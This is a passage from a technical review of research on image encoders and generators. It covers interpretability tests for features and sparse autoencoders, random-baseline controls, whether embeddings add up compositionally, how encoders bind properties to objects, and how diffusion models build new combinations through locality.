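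### Does recombination require generation?

Brady and colleagues offer another explanation for the failures. They argue that most systems learn an encoder, which goes directly from a picture to its factors, when they should take a generative approach, which learns how factors produce a picture and then works backwards.

Under their assumptions, if blocks contribute separately, a decoder must keep the effect of changing one block independent of changes to another. This means the mixed second derivatives of the picture with respect to any two blocks are zero. The same rule applies to every combination of blocks, including unseen ones, and a programmer can build it into the network or add a penalty for breaking it. The matching rule for an encoder holds only on the surface that real pictures form in the space of possible pixel values, and nobody knows the shape of that surface where pictures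 are missing from training. An encoder could still learn the right function, but there is no practical way to impose it in advance.

They tested this on photorealistic synthetic pictures of one or two animals against a background, and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The table shows the range across three kinds of encoder trained from scratch, two with labels and one without.

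| Unseen combination | Accuracy on familiar combinations | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 99.8–100% | 0.002–7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 99.9–100% | 53–65% |
| Two animals | 99.9–100% | 96–99.9% |

The two animals never overlapped, so the last row agrees with Montero and colleagues' finding that factors affecting separate pixels are easy to recombine.

Brady and colleagues then used a decoder in two ways. In "search", the encoder makes a first guess at the factors, and the system adjusts that guess step by step until the decoder's picture matches the real one. In "replay", the system shuffles slots from different training pictures, has the decoder draw the new combinations and trains the encoder to recover the slots from the drawings. Replay raised accuracy substantially on unseen backgrounds, and search raised it further. Search also helped with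 unseen textures, where replay doesn't apply because a slot contains an animal together with its texture.

Less constrained decoders also worked in some of Brady and colleagues' tests. This supports the case for generation but suggests that the exact mathematical rule matters less than the theory implies. The scenes are also far simpler than ordinary photographs, and they describe scaling the approach as an open problem.

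The best evidence for the opposing case comes from the same experiments. Replacing the untrained encoder with a pretrained one raised accuracy on unseen backgrounds without a decoder. The gains were largest for encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, which had learned from very large datasets. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues had already suggested that a sufficiently rich training environment might make disentanglement unnecessary, and some pretrained encoders develop additive structure that nobody designed. Brady and colleagues accept that scale can work, but object that it takes far more data than a child needs.

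How much of this improvement comes from recombination is also unclear. The held-out pairs were new to the last stage of training, but a web-sized collection may well include an elephant on a beach or something close to it. Testing this would require training large encoders on collections with chosen pairings removed and the total amount of data kept the same. If accuracy on those pairings stayed high, that would mean varied data teaches networks to recombine. A fall to the level of the encoders trained from scratch would mean the large collections had mostly supplied the missing combinations.

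## Do people understand the features, and do they beat controls?

Researchers studying image encoders often judge for themselves whether a feature is readable, naming it from the pictures that activate it most. The name may not predict how the feature responds to other pictures, and people can sometimes name features even in an untrained network. To check for these problems, researchers ask people or programs to predict a feature's response to new pictures, and they measure how many readable features appear in controls such as untrained networks.

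### Asking people to predict

In the usual human test, a participant sees nine pictures that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it least. Two new pictures then appear, and the participant has to pick the one that activates the neuron more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave this test to more than 1,900 online workers, using 767 neurons from nine networks. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million pictures. With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, and their accuracy did not improve with larger networks or more training data. They did worse on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer,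 the newest designs, than on InceptionV1.

The 80% comes from the easiest version of the test, in which the two new pictures are among the most and least activating in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested pictures with less extreme activations. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile of activation and kept falling at the 95th and 85th. Neurons that people predicted well in the easy version often did badly in the harder ones. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at moderate levels, so there was no sign that the neurons were doing something different there. People seem to have recognised the extreme cases without understanding the neurons' general behaviour. Neurons that were active on fewer pictures were no easier to predict, which is slight evidence against the idea that sparse features are clearer.

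These results are hard to reconcile with Cammarata's report that nearly all last-layer neurons in a ConvNeXt-style network are readable. The difference may come partly from what each team measured. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled many layers and included the outputs of residual blocks, where even some researchers who think single neurons are readable expect mixed concepts. Their participants had only 18 pictures to judge from, whereas Cammarata's team could trace connections and look at what lowers a neuron's activation.

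The 50% baseline is also too low. A neuron with random weights may respond to brightness, and anyone can see that nine pictures are bright and nine are dark. People might therefore score well above 50% on an untrained network, and without a score for one, it is unclear how much of the 80% reflects learning. The study predates the current self-supervised encoders, so it is now mainly useful as an example of how to run such a test. Later studies have tended to replace most of the human judges with programs.

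### Why synthetic pictures mislead

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with feature visualizations, which are synthetic pictures generated to activate a neuron. For every network, these helped people less than real photographs did. When the new pictures came from the 99th percentile, people who had seen only visualizations did little better than chance.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a neuron's visualization can look very different from what the neuron responds to in photographs. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that could tell photographs from visualizations with 99.5% accuracy. One altered neuron responded to feathers in photographs, but the visualization procedure drew a doughnut because the classifier switched the signal to a different path. Altering the entire last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy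 on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Few people would build such a network except to deceive an auditor, so the more important experiment used an unaltered InceptionV1. Each neuron in its last layer corresponds to a known class, such as a type of cat. Geirhos and colleagues fed each neuron's visualization back into the network and compared the activations in earlier layers with those from photographs of the same class. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. A cat neuron's visualization could therefore activate that neuron while most of the network responds differently than it does to photographs of cats.

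Visualizations also have a mathematical limit because they show only where a neuron's response is highest. Two neurons can peak at the same picture even if one responds to almost nothing else and the other responds to half of all photographs. Geirhos and colleagues prove that a neuron's highest and lowest points are not enough to predict even whether a new picture's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum, unless one already knows a great deal about the neuron. They recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. Cammarata's team changed its procedure so that synthetic pictures would follow the same path through the network as real ones, and the layer-by-layer comparison would be a good way to check how well that worked.

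### Automating the judge

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000, and current SAEs have more features than that. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the participant with a program that picks whichever new picture looks most like one of the nine examples. The program's choices matched people's moderately well in the early layers of one network (AUC up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance), but less well in later layers. This is a serious limitation because the later layers represent the objects and scenes that most people want to read.

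Chiaburu and colleagues took a different approach in September 2026, adapting a score from language-model research that depends on explanations in words:

1. Train an SAE on an encoder's patch embeddings.
2. Divide each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and have a vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5, caption every square.
3. Find the ten pictures that activate a feature most. Give a language model the captions from five of them, together with the feature's activation in each square on a scale of 0 to 10, and ask what the feature responds to.
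4. Give the model this explanation and the captions from the other five pictures and five random ones, and have it predict the activation in all 160 squares.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The model labeled one feature as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions of that feature's activations correlated with the real ones at 0.76. When the researchers shuffled the captions as a control, the average score across features fell to −0.01.

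A small study compared the method with human judgement by asking people to explain two DINOv2 features, one for branches and one for water, and then predict activations on a three-point scale. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable explanations. Their average scores were 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, while the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 pictures, the model's and people's scores correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The scores seem related, but the estimate is very imprecise, and branches and water are easy to name. Captions rarely mention the angle of an edge or the depth of a surface, so a clear feature for either could get a low score.

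### Do the usual measurements agree?

The main experiment covered 27 combinations of three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained on labels), three sets of pictures (birds, 100 ImageNet classes and the Caltech 101 objects) and three kinds of SAE. One kind, matching pursuit, adds one direction at a time, always choosing the one that best fits what is still unexplained. Each dictionary had 12,288 features, and the scores are averages over about 200 of them.

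| Kind of SAE | Features active per patch | Automated score | Highest similarity between two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 50% | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| Top-k | 20% | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.84 to 0.99 |

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the standard measurements do not track the automated score. Across their 27 sets of averages, the automated score has a correlation of −0.33 with the monosemanticity score, 0.22 with the variance explained, −0.18 with the share of active features and −0.16 with the highest similarity between directions. None of these correlations is distinguishable from chance, which with 27 data points would require a size of about 0.38 or more.

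The share of active features also correlated strongly, at −0.91, with the highest similarity between directions, so sparser codes tended to have closer duplicates among their directions. The linear representation hypothesis would suggest the opposite, that sparse codes go together with nearly orthogonal directions. The distance of the directions from real embeddings correlated at 0.79 with the share of active features and at −0.87 with the highest similarity.

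These strong correlations are less informative than they look because the share of active features is nearly constant within each kind of SAE, so they effectively compare three kinds of SAE rather than 27 independent cases. The ReLU SAEs had about 6,000 features active per patch, which is hardly sparse. Their highest similarity was 0.3146 on all three sets of pictures for DINOv2, and 0.2111 on all three for both of the other encoders. Dictionaries fitted to different data should not give the same value to four decimal places, so training probably left these directions close to their random starting values. If so, the ReLU SAEs, which scored better than the top-k SAEs, were an accidental random-dictionary control.

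The disagreement with the monosemanticity score is also partly technical. The version in this study divides by the total number of picture pairs, so a feature that is active on only a few pictures scores close to zero however similar those pictures are. The practical advice still holds, because accurate reconstruction didn't guarantee features that a model could explain. But the experiment doesn't show that all measures of readability are unrelated to one another.

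On bird pictures, SAE features from DINOv2's final layer had an average automated score of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the original embedding coordinates. At layer 5 the scores were 0.40 and 0.28, but most of the original coordinates gave no usable result there because the real and predicted activations were all zero. The final-layer result is modest evidence for directions over embedding coordinates, but not over neurons inside the layers.

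### Comparing features with human labels

Some datasets already come with labels for what each picture shows. CUB, a collection of bird photographs, lists properties such as wing colour and belly pattern. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used these labels to inspect SAE features and found, for example, that the pictures that activated one feature most strongly showed four species of gull with the same listed properties.

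Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, turned this kind of inspection into a measurement. They count a feature as active if its value is above zero and compare the pictures it selects with the pictures that have a given label. The F1 score combines precision, the share of selected pictures that have the property, with recall, the share of pictures with the property that the feature selects:

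F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An SAE may divide one human concept among several features, so the method can combine them. Suppose four of ten birds have striped bellies. Feature A is active on two of the four and on no other birds, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Feature B is active on the other two and on one plain bird, which gives an F1 of 0.57. If the method counts the concept as present when either feature is active, it selects all four striped birds and one plain one, and F1 rises to 0.89. The method keeps adding the feature that best covers the pictures still missing, and stops when F1 no longer improves.

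With thousands of features to choose from, some will match a label by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an SAE of the same size with random weights. A good match can still be misleading, since a feature for beaches would match many labels that describe gulls. They therefore also made pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in one property, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped. If the matches are right, this change should switch on the features matched to "striped" and switch off those matched to "solid".

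On CLIP and DINOv2, the matching score and the edited-picture score were the only measures in the study that reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less accurately to the edits, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. Choosing a size by the matching score alone would therefore have led to too large a dictionary.

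This is better evidence for image SAEs than a gallery of top pictures, because it has a random control and changes the concept itself. But it can only test concepts on the list, so a feature for the direction of light would get no credit from labels about birds, even if people could predict it perfectly. The control also uses embeddings from a trained encoder, so the comparison shows that training the SAE matters but doesn't show that the readable concepts depend on what the encoder learned.

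### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

An untrained network still preserves much of the information in its input. For instance, patches of blue sky are likely to have similar embeddings even if every weight is random, and an SAE could learn a feature for them. A person could name the feature "sky" and predict well when it activates, although the network had learned nothing about skies.

The most detailed test of this possibility uses text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model read an explanation of each feature and judged whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated it. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. When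 the researchers replaced the input with noise that had no consistent meaning, scores fell almost to chance. Much of the readability therefore seems to have come from the text.

However, the features differed. In the trained models, features in later layers depended less on single words, while those in random networks stayed close to individual words at every depth. The readability score did not reflect this difference. Similarly, an untrained image encoder might have clear features for colour and texture but none that responds to dogs whatever the viewing angle, and a test that counts only correct predictions could still rate it equal to a trained encoder.

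*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. One version had fixed random directions in the decoder, so only the encoder could learn when to use them. Another had a fixed random encoder, so only the activation thresholds and the decoder could be learned. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table compares ordinary SAEs with the strongest of these baselines on each measure. All its results come from a language model, Gemma-2-2B.

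| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Strongest random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated readability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In a separate experiment that doesn't depend on language, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data by mixing 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of four SAE designs explained roughly two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions, while a top-k SAE recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real data, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, and all four found mostly the common features. An image SAE could similarly reconstruct embeddings well but miss most rare objects.

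The only test on a real image encoder was informal. Korznikov and colleagues showed pictures at several activation levels for trained and random SAEs on four layers of CLIP. Some trained features were clearer at layers 3 and 9, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They give no scores, so the comparison is a reason to run a proper control, not evidence that image SAEs fail one.

### The case for the defence

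People who use SAEs can object that these baselines are less random than they sound. Readability tests are based on what activates a feature, which the encoder determines. If only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn meaningful activation patterns. The version with a frozen encoder is a better control for readability, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

Even the soft-frozen directions can still change considerably. If a random direction r and a concept direction c are at right angles, the direction 0.8r + 0.6c stays within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with the concept, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the limit makes it practically impossible for a feature to match an arbitrary concept direction exactly, but a feature can be useful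 without an exact match.

Ordinary SAEs also had a statistically significant advantage in all 30 detailed comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 on recognising concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. Heap and colleagues note earlier studies in which SAEs did distinguish trained networks from random ones, in a one-layer language model and in networks trained on chess. For image encoders, the edited bird pictures are more direct evidence in favour of SAEs.

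These replies are reasonable grounds for thinking that SAEs learn something, but a high readability score alone still can't show that the directions are the ones the network uses, because the score barely changes when most of each direction is random.

### A blind comparison on one encoder

DINOv2 would be a good encoder for a decisive test, because it learned without labels and several of the competing claims concern it. Researchers could draw 200 features at random from each of these sources:

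- neurons inside DINOv2's layers
- coordinates of its embeddings
- random directions in the same space
- features of an ordinary SAE
- features of an SAE with a frozen random encoder
- features of an SAE trained on an untrained copy of DINOv2

Raters would not know where a feature came from. They would see examples and then predict its response to new pictures, including ones that resemble the examples but don't activate the feature. Some of the new pictures should be line drawings or unusual scenes.

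The pairs would need careful matching. An SAE feature may be zero on 99% of pictures, so its 95th percentile is also zero, while a random direction has a different value for nearly every picture. One solution is to set a threshold for each neuron or direction so that it counts as active on the same share of pictures as a typical SAE feature, and then choose test pictures from the same ranks above the threshold.

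Testing 200 features from each of the six sources, with 30 answers per feature, would require 36,000 answers and cost about $4,500 at the price Zimmermann and colleagues estimated. If the scores of features from one source had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, their average would have a standard error of about one point, so a five-point gap between sources would be easy to detect.

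If neurons did as well as SAE features and both clearly beat random directions, Cammarata's view would extend to an encoder trained without labels. If the ordinary SAE clearly beat every other source, that would favour sparse directions. If random directions came close, most of the apparent readability would come from the pictures. The untrained copy would need a further check, because its features might do well only on colour and texture. Raters could repeat that part with pairs matched for colour and texture, which would leave objects and their parts as the main clues.

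The researchers should also report how much of the embedding the well-predicted features account for. They could fill a convincing gallery from an SAE with 500 clear features and 11,000 obscure ones, even if the clear ones left most of what DINOv2 represents unexplained.

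## Can image representations be recombined?

Even if people could predict every feature of an encoder, they wouldn't know whether the features combine properly in a scene that is new to the encoder. Researchers mostly test this by measuring how an embedding changes when one property of a picture changes, adding up several such changes, and comparing the total with the embedding of an actual picture that has all of them.

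### Predicting a fourth picture from three

Suppose an encoder gives a red disc the embedding (1, 1), a red square (1, 4) and a blue disc (5, 1). Changing the disc to a square adds (0, 3), and changing red to blue adds (4, 0). If each change has the same effect on every picture, the blue square should be at

(1, 4) + (5, 1) − (1, 1) = (5, 4)

Suppose the encoder actually puts it at (4.4, 3.2). The error is (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. The predicted point is a distance of 5 from the red disc, so the prediction misses by 20% of that distance.

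For larger sets of pictures, the usual measure is R², the share of the variance in the embeddings that a sum of one vector per property explains. The best sum for these four embeddings has an R² of 0.99. However, a grid this small is so easy to fit that four random embeddings would average about 0.67, so an R² means little without a baseline.

### An argument that embeddings have to add up

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that any encoder that handles new combinations reliably must have embeddings that add up in this way. They describe pictures by a grid of k concepts with n values each. Six concepts with ten values make a million combinations, and a training set contains only a small part of them. The encoder stays frozen while a linear readout for each concept learns from some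 of the combinations. They set three requirements:

- Divisibility means that every combination has a region of the embedding space where the readouts give the right value for every concept.
- Transferability means that readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations are correct on the whole grid.
- Stability means that readouts trained on any two permitted sets give every picture the same probabilities.

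The main result covers concepts with two values and readouts trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. The permitted training sets can be all those with just over half of the combinations. They can also be all "crosses", each made of one picture and the k pictures that differ from it in a single concept. If the requirements hold, every embedding is an exact sum

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k

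with one vector for each concept's value. The changes for different concepts are also at right angles, as (0, 3) and (4, 0) are in the example. The converse is true as well: embeddings with this structure meet the requirements.

The proof is easiest to follow with two colours and two shapes:

1. When a linear readout can separate two classes perfectly, gradient descent turns it towards the max-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between them. Its weight vector w runs along the shortest line between the classes, counting every weighted average of a class's pictures as part of the class. One can scale the readout so that pictures at the edges of the gap score +1 or −1.
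2. Train the colour readout on the red disc, the red square and the blue disc. The blue disc is the only blue picture, so it must be at the edge of the gap. Every picture is the only one of its colour in some cross, and stability makes the readout the same for all crosses. So every picture scores exactly +1 or −1 for colour, whatever its shape. The same reasoning applies to shape.
3. The shortest line from the blue disc meets the red class at some average of the red disc and the red square. In another cross, the shortest line from the red disc meets the blue class at some average of the blue disc and the blue square. Going from blue to red, both lines have the same length and direction, because the readout is the same. But any share of a square in the first average would make the picture less disc-like along the way, and any share in the second would make it more disc-like. Both shares must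 therefore be zero, and the line runs straight between the two discs.
4. The same is true of the two squares, so changing the colour shifts every picture by the same vector, as addition requires. Changing the shape leaves the colour score alone, so that shift is at right angles to w and therefore to the colour shift.

The requirements also set a minimum size for the embedding. If there are k two-valued concepts, each needs a boundary, and together the boundaries have to cut the space into at least 2ᵏ regions, one for each combination. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so an embedding of two numbers can't separate the eight combinations of three concepts. In general, the number of dimensions d must be at least k. The number of values per concept doesn't change this minimum, because any number of values can lie along one line. The minimum is compatible with superposition,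 because superposition relies on most concepts being absent, whereas here the readouts have to recognise every combination.

A stricter design requires a readout to give one fixed score whenever a value matches and another whenever it doesn't. This raises the minimum number of dimensions to 1 + k(n − 1) for k concepts with n values each. With 100 concepts and 50 values each, the minimum is 4,901 instead of 100, while a typical image encoder has around a thousand.

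### How much depends on stability

The proof depends mainly on stability, which is a strong assumption. In the example with the misplaced blue square, a colour readout trained on the other three pictures puts its boundary where the first number equals 3. One trained on the two red pictures and the blue square puts it at 2.7. The two readouts give different probabilities, so stability fails. Yet colour and shape readouts trained on any of the four possible crosses classify all four pictures correctly. So an encoder can handle every new combination even if its representations don't add up exactly.

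Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work. They also point out that in their theory, only the readouts are retrained, whereas in practice a company trains the encoder once on one dataset. The theorem is best read as describing an ideal, and it doesn't establish how far a useful encoder can depart from that ideal.

### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

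Uselis and colleagues measured how close three families of encoders come to the ideal. They used image datasets with known properties, such as dSprites, in which simple shapes vary in kind, angle, size, colour, and horizontal and vertical position. To estimate the vector for a value such as "heart", they averaged the embeddings of all pictures with that value. They kept only the part of the embedding space that the readouts use, and rescaled it so that a few strong directions couldn't dominate the result.

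The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Every encoder beat the baseline on every set of pictures, but roughly half the variance is unexplained. The calculation estimates the vectors from the whole grid, so it measures how well a sum describes known combinations, which is easier than predicting a missing one.

The evidence that directions for different concepts are close to right angles is clearer. Their average cosine similarity was 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 would be a right angle, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Directions within the same concept had a similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55. Many concepts needed few dimensions. Those with a natural order, such as size, needed four or fewer, and often two or fewer.

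In the most relevant test for recombination, linear readouts were trained on 10% of the combinations and tested on another 10%. Encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on the unseen combinations in all three image sets, and an untrained CLIP had the lowest R² and accuracy. The pattern held for many training set sizes and when caption embeddings replaced the trained readouts.

This correlation supports the theory well, but it doesn't show that additive representations cause higher accuracy. Better training could raise both R² and accuracy, and a badly fitted readout could lower both, since R² is calculated using the readouts. An experiment could test for causation by training several copies of one encoder with different penalties for departing from a sum, then checking whether accuracy on new combinations rises as the representations become more additive. The image datasets are also mostly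 synthetic, and their combinations are new to the readouts but not always to the encoders.

### Adding up blurred and sharp versions of a picture

The parts can be wavelet components instead of concepts, as in *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations* (Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). A wavelet transform splits a picture into one blurred copy and three images of fine detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). The four images add up exactly to the original. The researchers passed each one through a vision transformer, combined the four class-token embeddings and gave the result to the network's own classifier.

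| How the embeddings are combined | Accuracy, four parts | Accuracy, seven parts |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture, not split | 79% | 83% |
| Plain sum | 13% | 0.5% |
| Sum with learned weights | 77–78% | 48–51% |

The seven parts come from splitting the blurred copy again. Purushottamdas and colleagues conclude that the embeddings approximately compose with four parts. The learned weights suggest a simpler explanation, that the result comes mainly from the blurred copy. In one version, the weights were 2.02 for the blurred copy and −0.18, 0.43 and 0.18 for the details. One of the two wavelets makes the blurred copy by averaging 2 × 2 blocks of pixels, which hardly changes most photographs. The classifier might have reached nearly 77% on the blurred copy alone, but the study doesn't report that control.

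The failure of the plain sum isn't good evidence against composition either. The blue-square prediction adds two embeddings and subtracts one, so anything that all embeddings share appears once in the result, whereas a plain sum of four embeddings contains it four times. A fairer version would subtract the embedding of a blank picture three times.

### The binding problem

Adding up concepts has a more serious limit when a picture contains two objects. The sum of "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" is the same whether the cube or the ball is red. Working out which properties belong together is called the binding problem. Researchers studied it in human vision long before they studied it in neural networks.

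The two imaginary encoders from the introduction show the difficulty. We can represent a scene by adding the embeddings of its objects. In Q, whose embeddings are perfect sums of shape and colour, a red disc with a blue square gives (0, 0), and so does a red square with a blue disc. In P, the same two scenes give (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2). The results for P differ because its third neuron multiplies shape by colour, but that neuron also prevents P's embeddings from being perfect sums.

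This puts binding in conflict with the theorem's ideal. If a scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' embeddings, and each of those is an exact sum of concept vectors, the scene's embedding cannot show which colour goes with which shape. The theorem is about recognising separate concepts, and its authors acknowledge that a list of concepts leaves out binding.

### What CLIP does with two objects

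CLIP recognises colours and shapes but often confuses which colour goes with which shape when it matches pictures with captions. Yet a probe trained on the picture embeddings alone can recover the pairings. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) tries to explain this difference.

In one study, the embedding of a two-object scene was close to a sum of two object vectors. On one set of synthetic pictures, R² was 0.75 to 0.84 for CLIP and 0.78 to 0.86 for DINOv2, depending on how the researchers estimated the vectors. For an untrained network, it was 0.47 to 0.53. The researchers could also edit a scene's embedding by subtracting one object vector and adding another. In CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple solid shapes, the edited CLIP embedding almost always matched the intended scene best.

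The object vectors contain information beyond their concepts. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from CLIP's embeddings, accuracy on single concepts fell from 94% to 5%, but accuracy on whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both to about 2% or less. The pattern was much the same in the untrained network, where object accuracy fell from 71% to 66% after the first subtraction and to zero after the second. This explains how a probe can succeed, but it doesn't show that CLIP learned to bind concepts into objects through training.

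The next experiment tested whether there is a general rule for turning concepts into objects. A small network learned to predict scene embeddings from lists of the objects' colours and shapes, then made predictions for scenes with held-out objects. The predicted embeddings usually had the right concepts, but for image encoders they had the right objects less than 20% of the time. A larger network didn't help. CLIP seems to store each object partly as a special case, which may be why its image encoder and caption encoder disagree about unfamiliar objects.

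Transformers can learn a general rule, however. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small transformers from scratch on symbolic descriptions of scenes, and with enough variety in training, they recognised objects that weren't in their training data almost perfectly. Training had to include about half of the possible objects when there were 400, but only about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. Across roughly 500 models, those that did best on new objects had embeddings that fitted a formula that multiplies concept vectors as well as adding them, as P's third neuron does.

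### Summary tokens and patches

DINOv2 shows a similar pattern. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure binding in bits. Let O be a list recording which of the possible objects are present, and let Z be the embedding. The binding information is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

which is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing the embedding, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They estimate the second term from the errors of a trained probe, so a weak probe gives too low a figure. To separate binding from simply knowing which colours and shapes are present, they also subtract the information about those.

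Each test picture contains 18 objects, with 8 possible colours and 8 possible shapes. The uncertainty about the objects is 39.9 bits per picture. The table shows how much of this uncertainty the probes removed, before and after allowing for colours and shapes. A quadratic probe can use products of pairs of numbers in the embedding.

| Part of DINOv2 | Probe | Binding information recovered | After allowing for colours and shapes |
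|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | Linear | 14% | 1% |
| Class token | Quadratic | 45% | 38% |
| Class token | Deep network | 49% | 42% |
| All patch tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 92% | 94% |

The class token contains less than half of the binding information, and a linear probe recovers almost none of it beyond the colours and shapes. The quadratic probe recovers most of what the deep network recovers, which again suggests that products of concepts encode the binding.

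Binding is much easier with all the patches, because the attention probe learns to pick out the patch that shows the object in question, and that patch has to describe only one object. This is partly because the objects in these pictures didn't overlap. Huang and colleagues ran a separate test on CLEVR scenes, where objects can hide one another. Using the class token and an average of the patches, they recovered 59% of the binding information when the camera angle was high and 45% when it was low.

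Still, a network may not use information that a probe can find. Vision-language models usually receive all the patches and still make binding errors. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that such models link properties through a kind of spatial label based on an object's location, not its appearance. They traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to find a green T among green Ls and red Ts. Its attention went mainly to the distractors that shared a colour or a letter with the target. Reusing one vector for "green" makes recombination possible, but here it also seems to cause this interference.

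### How image generators make new combinations

A picture generator allows a more direct test because people can look at the result. Most current research on recombination in generators concerns diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little at each step until a picture remains. At each step, the network estimates the score, ∇ log p(x | c). For every pixel of the noisy picture x, the score gives the change that would most increase the picture's probability given the request c.

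A network that learned the scores of its training set perfectly would only reproduce training pictures. Real networks can make new pictures because they learn something simpler. Kamb and Ganguli proposed in 2024 that the simplification is locality. If the change to each pixel depends only on nearby pixels, the model can assemble a picture from pieces of many training pictures.

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extended this idea to models that follow requests. Outsiders can rarely check whether a commercial model's training set contained a particular combination, so Bradley trained small models on CLEVR scenes and asked them for more objects than any training picture contained, marking where the objects should go. The table shows the largest number of objects at which each model still succeeded at least some of the time.

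| Objects per training picture | Request marks every object | Request marks one object | Request marks one object, locality built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1–3 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 1–5 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

Bradley explains the successes with "local conditional scores", in which the score at a pixel depends on only a few other pixels and on only the relevant part of the request. Suppose each part of a request, cⱼ, controls its own separate set of pixels, Mⱼ. The probability of a picture is then a product:

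p(x | c) = p × p(pixels in M₁ | c₁) × p(pixels in M₂ | c₂) × …

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only one term of the sum contains any given pixel. The score at that pixel therefore does not depend on any other part of the request. Bradley proves the converse, so a distribution has this product form exactly when its scores are local. A model that has learned what to do around one marked location can then do the same around nine locations.

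The measurements were consistent with this account. In the model that reached seven objects, pixels responded mainly to nearby marks during the early, noisy steps that determine the layout. In the models that failed, pixels responded to distant marks or to none. Bradley then changed the design of a failing model to enforce locality and kept the pictures and requests the same. Its limit rose from two objects to nine. Another failing model, which received the locations as a list, improved from three to nine.

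This is strong evidence that locality can produce new combinations, because it comes from an intervention. But objects in CLEVR barely affect one another, whereas a style such as "watercolour" changes every pixel. For such cases, Bradley suggests that the separation may be among a network's internal features instead. In SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, each word in a prompt influenced every part of the image about equally. When Bradley asked for a horse with a dog to its left and a cat to its right, the model rarely placed all three animals correctly.

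SDXL's internal features weakly supported the theory. Directions for concepts of the same type, such as two animals, had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.47, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 for different types, such as an animal and a painting style. Directions for different types were still far from the right angles the theory requires. The ratio between the two ranges, 1.4 to 1.6, was also not much higher than the 1.42 that Bradley measured in the pixels. A smaller model with a known training set did produce an image of a cow jumping over a candlestick, which that set didn't contain.

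### Where the arithmetic fails

Another way to make a new combination is to add scores directly. To draw a room with a couch and a painting, the model computes

score(couch) + score(painting) − score(empty room)

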